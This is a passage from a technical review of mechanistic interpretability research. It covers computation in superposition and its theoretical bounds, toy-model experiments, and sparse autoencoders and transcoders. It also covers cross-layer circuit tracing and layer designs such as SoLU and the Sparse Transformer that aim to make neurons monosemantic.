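These theorems describe what happens as m becomes very large, and the savings at realistic sizes may be small. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, the main factor in the first bound, the eighth power of the logarithm, is about 25 billion. The obvious solution needs about 500 billion neurons, only about 20 times as many, and this comparison leaves out the constant in the bound and the accuracy required.

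*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit in the other direction, on how few neurons a network can have. It considers a single network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, depending on its weights. For example, each task might be to output k features in a particular order. There are k! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(k!) bits, or roughly k log k. A network with a fixed number of layers, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits, so n must be at least on the order of √(k log k).

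The same limit applies to networks that must compute any given list of k pairwise ANDs, even if they are allowed to make mistakes on some fraction of the inputs. Storing k features, by contrast, can take as few as about log k neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features need about 20 neurons to store and about 4,500 to compute. Adler and Shavit also built a network that computes such lists without error using about √k · log k neurons, which is close to the minimum. This result holds when at most a small, fixed number of inputs are on at once.

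Hänni and colleagues' first result falls below this limit without contradicting it. Computing all pairwise ANDs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. Their first construction also receives each input separately, whereas Adler and Shavit require both inputs and outputs to be in superposition.

Under this limit, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. That rules out the exponential packing that geometry alone would allow, but it leaves plenty of room for superposition. With 3,072 neurons, the limit is about 800,000 features, or more than 250 per neuron, again ignoring constants. A real MLP layer doesn't match the assumptions exactly, so the figure only indicates scale.

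### Does training find these solutions?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never reach them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies computing all pairwise ANDs, also argues that the 2022 toy models involve largely trivial computation.

Hänni and colleagues partly answered this by proving that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a suitable linear readout can already recover every pairwise AND approximately. Training would then only have to strengthen what is already there. But this result also weakens a common type of evidence. As Shi and colleagues note, reading an AND from a trained model's activations doesn't show that the model learned to compute it or uses it.

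A more direct test is to train a network that has too few neurons for its task and examine what it learned. Three studies, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, did this with nearly the same network and reached different conclusions.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tests a method of splitting up a network's weights on a network with 50 ReLU neurons. The network receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each. A fixed random matrix assigns each input a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the same matrix reads the outputs back. The residual stream can carry the x term unchanged, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

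The naive solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error and spread the computation for each input over several neurons, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish it from superposition.

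Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles; the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.03. Each input therefore leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs along the residual stream. If E is the matrix that assigns the directions, the stream delivers EᵀE x instead of x, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

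ReLU(x) + M x, where M = I − EᵀE

and I is the identity matrix. The term M x mixes the inputs linearly and has nothing to do with computing ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain one-layer network on this target and varied M. When M was zero and the inputs were sparse, the network no longer beat the naive solution, whose error is 1/12 (0.0833) per active input. The advantage grew with the size of the random entries in M, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. A network trained with mixing returned to the naive error as soon as training continued without mixing, so the better solution depended on the mixing itself, not just on its help in training. The neurons' reading and writing directions also lay mostly in the 50 directions that M emphasized most.

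This is good evidence that the original result did not demonstrate computation in superposition, but it doesn't fully explain the network. A solution that the researchers built by hand from M beat the naive error but not the trained network's. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single training runs.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing. Their network has the same 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and each input is active 2% of the time. With the usual squared error, training again produced the naive solution. They then replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. One error of 1 and one of 0 give the same total loss as two errors of 0.71 under squared error, but as two errors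 of 0.84 under the fourth power. Training with the fourth power therefore favors handling all the features imperfectly over ignoring some completely.

The network now handled all 100 features about equally well. To measure this, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the error across features by the mean error. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. The loss of a stronger baseline, which adds a constant to the outputs it can't compute, was still 26 times the network's.

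The weights form a code similar to the one that packs six features into four neurons. Each feature switches on 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The input weights fall into two clear groups, around 0.34 for the neurons in a feature's code and around −0.02 for the rest. The output matrix nearly inverts the input matrix. When the researchers moved the activations one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature that uses the same number of neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every case.

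They could also replace the network with a much simpler description. Besides the list of which neurons each feature uses, it needed only three numbers (the two weight values and a scale for the output) to reach a loss 1.13 times that of the original. A code they designed did equally well, as long as its features shared few neurons. Sharing neurons does make the network less accurate. Its outputs are only about 81% of the correct values, since smaller outputs also reduce the leakage into inactive features.

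This is the strongest evidence so far that training can produce the kind of shared code that Hänni and colleagues described, although their proof concerns ANDs of inputs that are 0 or 1. Work on other tasks provides some support as well. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their own techniques in small networks trained by gradient descent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite a concurrent study by Gibson in which a network trained to identify its active inputs also learned a binary code. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also describes the fourth-power solution as computing in superposition.

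However, with the task and number of neurons unchanged, the choice of loss determined whether the neurons were shared or monosemantic. Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, since Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network shared neurons when trained with it. That network differed in other ways, including a final ReLU that removes negative interference. Developers train language models with cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the actual next token. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how much computation in superposition to expect in a language model.

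### Early evidence from language models

The best-known early search for superposition in language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called sparse probes, to detect a known property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, the property may have its own neuron, but if a few more improve detection markedly, it may be spread across several. They tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, parts of speech and facts about people.

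In early layers, they found many neurons that each responded to many unrelated word sequences. One of their examples, the compound "social security", can be identified from a combination of neurons that each also fire on many other phrases, just as one feature in the four-neuron code can be identified from two ambiguous neurons. Superposition would make sense here, because there are far more common phrases than neurons and only a few can occur at any one position.

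They also compared the models' weights with those of toy models, in which superposition tends to produce large input weights and negative biases. By this measure, the first quarter of the MLP layers had substantially more superposition than the rest, but in the middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as Python code. They stressed that they could not prove any neuron was monosemantic, because no one can check every possible input.

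These findings fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The weights are indirect evidence, because other causes could produce the same pattern. The probes show that a group of neurons carries information about a phrase, but not that later layers read it from that group. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't count a layer's features, so they couldn't show that it had more features than neurons.

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and others on such networks. Random starting weights sometimes linked several features more strongly to the same neuron than to any other, and training did not separate them.

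If superposition is the main reason neurons look polysemantic, researchers need to find the directions that represent features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does this with sparse autoencoders.

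## Learning a dictionary of features: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, the activation vector at each token is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers can see only the sum, so they have to work out both the list, known as a dictionary, and which of its entries are active on each token. Many papers call the learned entries "features", but "latents" is safer because an entry may not match anything the network uses.

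A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns such a dictionary from the first network's activations. The first network stays fixed while the SAE trains, and no one specifies the concepts in advance.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation vector. The SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

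x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces one number per latent, and most of these numbers should be zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector. Each column of W_dec is one latent's dictionary vector, and the decoder adds these vectors together in proportion to the latents' activations. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed vector. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by λ.

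The dictionary has to be larger than the layer because, in superposition, the layer has more features than neurons. With more dictionary vectors than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them add up to the same x, so the sparsity penalty is needed to select among them. Without it, the SAE could copy each ReLU neuron into its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing from the copy.

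Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard in general, so an encoder with a single layer can only approximate it. Bricken and colleagues considered stronger methods but worried that they might recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE has almost the same structure as an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar. It can also train on billions of activation vectors.

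### Decoding the four-neuron example

In the earlier code with six features and four neurons, each feature switches on a different pair of neurons. Suppose a dictionary contains one vector for each neuron and one for each feature, all of length 1. Neuron 1's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), and feature A's is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The L1 penalty then compares the possible readings of an activation vector as follows, leaving out the factor λ:

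| Activations | Reading | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Neurons 1 and 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Feature A | 1.41 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | All four neurons | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Features A and F | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Features B and E | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Features C and D | 2.83 |

When only A is on, the penalty is lower for using the single feature than for using the two neurons. This is how an SAE can learn a feature for what neurons 1 and 2 represent when they fire together, which neither represents alone.

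When all four neurons fire, any of three pairs of features can reconstruct the activations with the same L1 penalty of 2.83, so the code is ambiguous. Activating all six features at one third of full strength gives the same penalty, so L1 doesn't favor two active latents over six. Penalizing the number of active latents would rule out the six-latent solution, but the three pairs would still tie.

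The comparison depends on the dictionary vectors having equal lengths. Otherwise, training can shrink the penalty indefinitely by making the SAE's activations smaller and its dictionary vectors longer, without making the activations any sparser (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). Bricken's group fixed the lengths at 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its vector, which has the same effect.

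Even with that fixed, the L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. If only one latent is active, and its strength is f when it should be s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, feature A would come out at 1.31 instead of 1.41.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, often written L0, and the L1 penalty is a substitute for limiting it directly. Later designs limit that number more directly.

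Suppose only feature A is on and each row of the encoder matches its latent's dictionary vector. The reading for A is 1.41. B, C, D and E each share one neuron with A, so their readings are 0.71, and the reading for F is 0. A ReLU keeps all five positive readings. A bias of −0.71 would remove the four false ones, but it would also halve the reading for A. Larger encoder weights could restore A's reading only at one strength of A.

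TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, A keeps its full reading of 1.41 in the example. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs with squared error as the main loss and no L1 penalty. For the same number of active latents, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ReLU SAEs, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

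A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK, a variant that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, instead keeps the kB largest readings across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens can have more than k and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection.

JumpReLU has a separate threshold θ for each latent:

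JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 1, the example again keeps A at 1.41 and drops the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalize the number of active latents directly, which makes the thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in θ usually has no effect on a given token, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a few readings always lie close to the threshold. The researchers estimate the gradient from those readings. On Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

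In a large SAE dictionary, a latent for a specific case can take over from a general one, so that a latent for words starting with L doesn't activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 10,000, then all of them, and the loss adds up the errors. Because the early latents have to work without the later ones, the general latents must keep covering the specific cases. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) suggests that the method could help with transcoders too.

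Researchers compare most of these designs by how well they rebuild activations with a given number of latents. Gao and colleagues warn that reconstruction isn't the real goal, because an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would rebuild every vector perfectly with one active latent per token, but it wouldn't explain anything.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

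Bricken and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 that are now mainly of historical interest, but most later work follows the same pattern. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer, 512-neuron model. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096.

One of its latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron corresponded to it. Its dictionary vector had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

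To find out whether such latents were typical, one of the researchers rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one feature when judged by their strongest activations alone. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, but this result comes from one rater and 162 units in a tiny model.

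To measure how much of the MLP layer's effect the dictionary captured, they replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

To find out whether the method would work on a large model, Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were quite abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

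Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. They initialized each latent's encoder row to its dictionary vector and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct part of the remaining error.

Their results also show that an SAE's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure used. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance, measured against a baseline with those activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

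### Where to attach the dictionary

An SAE can rebuild any set of activations, and what its latents describe depends on the place.

Bricken's group trained their sparse autoencoder on the neuron activations, before W2 is applied. Each dictionary vector d therefore gives the weight of each neuron in a latent, and W2 d is the direction that the latent adds to the residual stream. For feature A in the four-neuron example, this direction is (w_1 + w_2)/√2, where w_1 and w_2 are the write vectors of the first two neurons.

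However, the SAE's loss treats every error in the neuron activations alike. In GPT-2 small, W2 discards most of the dimensions, so the dictionary may use latents to represent differences that never reach the rest of the model. It may also fail to capture a small difference that W2 amplifies.

After W2, the vectors have only 768 dimensions, and the SAE reconstructs what later layers receive from this layer. But different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same output, so we can no longer tell from the latents which neurons produced it.

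Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and it includes features that several layers built together. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there. But the stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so a latent doesn't show which layer computed it. Paulo and colleagues note that SAEs trained on neighboring points of the stream learn much the same latents, while those trained on neighboring MLP layers learn different ones.

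### Transcoders imitate the layer

In all three places, an SAE describes a set of activations without explaining how the model computed them. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer's computation with a sparser one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer. The loss is

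‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

A transcoder's formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder receives the layer's input and has to produce the layer's output. Its latents must therefore be used to approximate the layer's computation.

For the XOR layer from earlier, an SAE trained on the output needs only one latent, which fires whenever the output is 1. This latent is accurate but doesn't show how the output depends on a and b. A transcoder has to compute XOR from those inputs, and could do so with one latent for "a without b" and another for "b without a". A researcher can tell what each latent detects from its weights.

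The example also shows how a transcoder can mislead by reproducing a layer's outputs through a different mechanism. The original layer computed XOR with a "count" neuron and an "AND" neuron. If we rescale these neurons so that their write vectors have length 1, their activations add up to 4 when both inputs are on. The transcoder's two latents are both zero in that case, and the sparsity penalty is the same for both solutions on the other inputs. The penalty therefore favors the transcoder's solution over the layer's own.

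The main benefit of transcoders is in tracing circuits. If latent i in one layer has dictionary vector d_i, and latent j in a later layer has encoder row e_j, then i directly contributes

z_i (d_i · e_j)

to j's reading at the same token, with the rescaling step held fixed. The first factor depends on the text, but the second is a fixed connection weight, like the one between two neurons. With SAEs before and after an MLP layer, there is no such weight, because the connection passes through thousands of neurons whose response depends on everything else in the input. Researchers might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence without knowing whether it would in the next.

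Dunefsky's group tested the fixed weights on GPT-2 small by picking latents at random and working out what each detected without looking at any text that activated it. One latent drew on earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fired on semicolons inside citations, then confirmed this by checking the texts that activated it most strongly.

Transcoder latents seem about as easy to interpret as SAE latents, or somewhat easier. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind, Dunefsky's group found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference that could be due to chance.

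They also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one MLP layer, they kept only the transcoder latents that varied most across such prompts and zeroed the rest. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do equally well. But the neurons that vary most may not be the ones that matter most, and even the full transcoder didn't perform as well as the original layer.

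### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with 32 active latents can only add up 32 write vectors, and for as long as the same latents stay active, it acts as a linear map of rank 32 at most. A real MLP layer usually has many more neurons active, so its local behavior is much richer. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear path around the latents:

TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

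W_skip handles whatever part of the layer is roughly linear, which leaves the latents free for the rest.

One comparison of the designs used Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated the latent. Its judgments were right 74.6% of the time for SAEs, 85.4% for transcoders and 86.4% for skip transcoders. Replacing the layer's output with the SAE's raised Pythia's prediction error by 1.10%, compared with 1.23% for the plain transcoder and 0.73% for the skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the error by 0.53% and the SAE by 1.60%.

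This is good evidence for preferring skip transcoders to SAEs on MLP outputs. But part of the improvement comes from W_skip, a dense matrix that nobody has explained. The latents may be easier to understand partly because W_skip now contains what was hard to describe.

### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit tracing

A model may strengthen the same feature over several layers. Transcoders trained separately on each layer then learn similar latents, so a simple step appears as a long chain of latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones.

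For layer ℓ, let x^ℓ be the residual stream and y^ℓ the MLP layer's output. The latents' activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the imitation of y^ℓ adds up contributions from this layer and every earlier one:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The researchers train all the layers together. The loss adds up the squared errors for every layer and a sparsity penalty,

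λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

where w_i joins all of latent i's write vectors into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. Weak activations therefore pay roughly in proportion to their size, while strong ones pay little more than a flat fee for being active.

The largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the 10-million-latent transcoder replaced every MLP layer in the research model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident.

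Because a model that changes its answer half the time isn't a reliable stand-in, Ameisen's group add the transcoder's error back at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed when they study a particular prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and they can draw a graph of how latents influence one another. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote its first letter, and from those latents to "DAG".

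The cross-layer design makes the paths through these graphs much shorter, with an average of 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output, compared with 3.7 when each layer has a separate transcoder. The researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, rather than to unexplained errors, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. Both designs did better than the model's own neurons with weak activations removed, though supporters of using neurons have since challenged this comparison.

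A shorter graph may also leave out steps that the model takes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for a prompt about capitals showed Copenhagen latents and Denmark latents reinforcing one another through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, so its graph did not show this reinforcement.

To test the graphs, the researchers changed latents and compared the effects in the original model with those in the replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. When Claude answered "B" to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the "B" came from the correct option, but not how the model had identified that option as correct. Ameisen's group treat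 the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model.

### Open dictionaries

Training these dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so many researchers rely on published ones. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Anthropic released a library that draws circuit graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used that library to study how models handle different languages. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.

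Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts many of the dictionaries. On its blog, *The Residual Stream*, it announced additions for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026 and more SAEs in May and June. The methods are also used beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1.

### Factoring the neuron activations

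Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for groups of neurons that fire together, without training an encoder. They record a layer's activations before W2 on n tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization then approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices:

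A ≈ Z Y

Each of the k columns of Z is a latent, a list of weights on neurons, and Y contains each latent's strength on each token. The weights in Z can have either sign, which suits gated neurons. The strengths in Y can't be negative, so latents can only add to one another. The algorithm improves Z and Y in turn and keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. As with an SAE before W2, multiplying a column by W2 gives the latent's effect on the residual stream. The rows of Y show directly which tokens a latent came from.

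The researchers tested the method by amplifying a latent while the model continued the phrase "I think that". A language model judged whether the text expressed the latent's concept and remained fluent. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these latents beat both published SAEs for the layer's output and small SAEs trained on the same data. They often matched a method that receives labeled examples of each concept. They detected concepts in text about as well as the published SAEs.

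The results also suggest that neurons combine in an orderly way. In GPT-2 models, the latents for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Amplifying the core neurons raised the next-word scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores of the other six. Each core neuron would respond to every day, but it has a sensible meaning of its own. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, the features that share a neuron can be unrelated.

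However, Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 latents per layer, far fewer than the number of neurons in the layer. A dictionary of that size can find broad groups but can't show whether the layer has more features than neurons. The small SAEs were also a weak comparison, since SAEs are usually trained with many thousands of latents and on much more data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

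## The view that training does not reward alignment, so the layer should be changed

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn a second description of a trained layer without changing it. Some researchers would rather change the layer itself. They argue that training offers little reward for giving a feature its own neuron, because a model's predictions don't depend on which neurons supply a layer's output. A different layer could make training reward that alignment.

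How much such a layer worsens the network's text predictions is also evidence about why neurons respond to several features. If neurons mix features only because ordinary training doesn't discourage it, the changed network should predict about as well as the original. But if they mix features because the network has more features than neurons, it should predict worse unless the new layer is also wider.

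### Mixing with neurons to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, Lecomte and others use the term "incidental polysemanticity" for cases where features share a neuron because of the random starting weights, not because there are too few neurons. Their network resembles the toy model of superposition, but it has at least as many hidden units as features, and its loss includes an L1 penalty on the activations, which favors using few units per feature.

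Let w be a feature's weight on one unit, and let |W|² be the sum of the squares of all that feature's weights. If w is positive and no other feature interferes, training changes it at a rate proportional to

(1 − |W|²) w − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is larger for larger weights, while the second is the same for all of them. Weights above λ/(1 − |W|²) therefore grow and weights below it shrink. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and λ = 0.25, the threshold is about 0.38, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. Eventually the feature occupies a single unit, most likely the one where it happened to start with the largest weight.

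When n features are trained in m units, any two features start with their largest weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, the unit is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so the final ReLU removes the interference and training does not separate them. The expected number of pairs with opposite signs on a shared unit is about n²/(4m), which gives 64 pairs for 256 features in 256 units and 4 pairs for 256 features in 4,096 units. Networks trained at sizes across this range matched the formula closely.

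Adding spare neurons therefore reduces accidental sharing only slowly. By the same formula, a layer with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one.

But this network makes sharing unusually easy because only one feature is active at a time, so a shared unit never has to represent both at once. If the two features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors and training might undo it. The hidden units can also take negative values, unlike ordinary ReLU neurons.

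Features can also be orthogonal to one another and still not line up with the neuron axes, like the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the earlier example of two gated neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a layer that has as many neurons as features, but whose feature directions all lie at an angle to the neuron axes. A single rotation of the axes would recover all the features, but no rotation could do so under superposition, because the layer would have more features than axes.

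Shi and colleagues note that a neuron's responses alone don't show why it is polysemantic. No one has measured how many of the polysemantic neurons in a trained language model come from a shortage of neurons, from accidents of initialization or from rotation.

### SoLU: making spread-out features weaker

An early attempt to change the layer, now mainly of historical interest, came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. GELU multiplies each neuron's reading by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that reading alone. In their replacement, SoLU, the factor depends on all the readings in the layer:

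SoLU(z)_i = z_i · e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Large readings therefore suppress small ones. In a layer with four neurons, the readings (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The readings (2, 2, 2, 2) also form a vector of length 4, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature thus loses much more of its strength when it is spread over four neurons than when it sits on one.

To test the effect, some of the researchers examined 600 neurons from SoLU and ordinary models, spending a minute or two on each without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. With SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

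SoLU by itself made the models predict only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm step after SoLU, and the resulting models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

But LayerNorm rescales the vector of activations to a standard size, so it enlarges the vectors that SoLU had shrunk because they were spread across many neurons. The denominator in the SoLU formula cancels, so later layers receive the same vector they would if each neuron had applied z·e^z on its own.

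The researchers found signs that other features were getting through this way. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to fall on unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that some features had moved into small activations, where a researcher could easily miss them.

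The group saw circumstantial evidence for superposition in the drop in performance and its recovery once the layer could mix features again. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it was based only on strong activations. The rise to 60% therefore shows that SoLU made strong activations easier to interpret, not that 60% of the neurons were monosemantic.

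### The Sparse Transformer

Weak activations can't carry hidden features if the layer sets them to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built TopK, the selection step used in many sparse autoencoders, into the language model itself. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W2 TopK(ReLU(W1 x))

The output is then a sum of at most K write vectors, and no normalization step follows to enlarge what TopK has removed.

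They trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. All had five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The MLP layers came in seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Most of the analysis concerns a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active on each token.

GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and predicted its activity from the description, much as in the earlier comparison of transcoders with SAEs. Each neuron was active in half of its 20 test examples, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the average score for 100 neurons from each model. "Dense" means the layer had no TopK step.

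| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model by hand, over a range of activation strengths, and found that each responded to something specific. One fired on planning verbs such as "plan" and "brainstorm", another on the moral at the end of a story, and a third on loud noises.

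Comparison with the dense model of equal width separates the effect of TopK from the effect of having more neurons. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 dense neurons raised the score by 0.06, and adding TopK raised it by another 0.20. If a shortage of neurons were the only obstacle, we might expect eight times as many neurons to help more. This supports the view that ordinary training doesn't align features with neurons even when the layer has more neurons.

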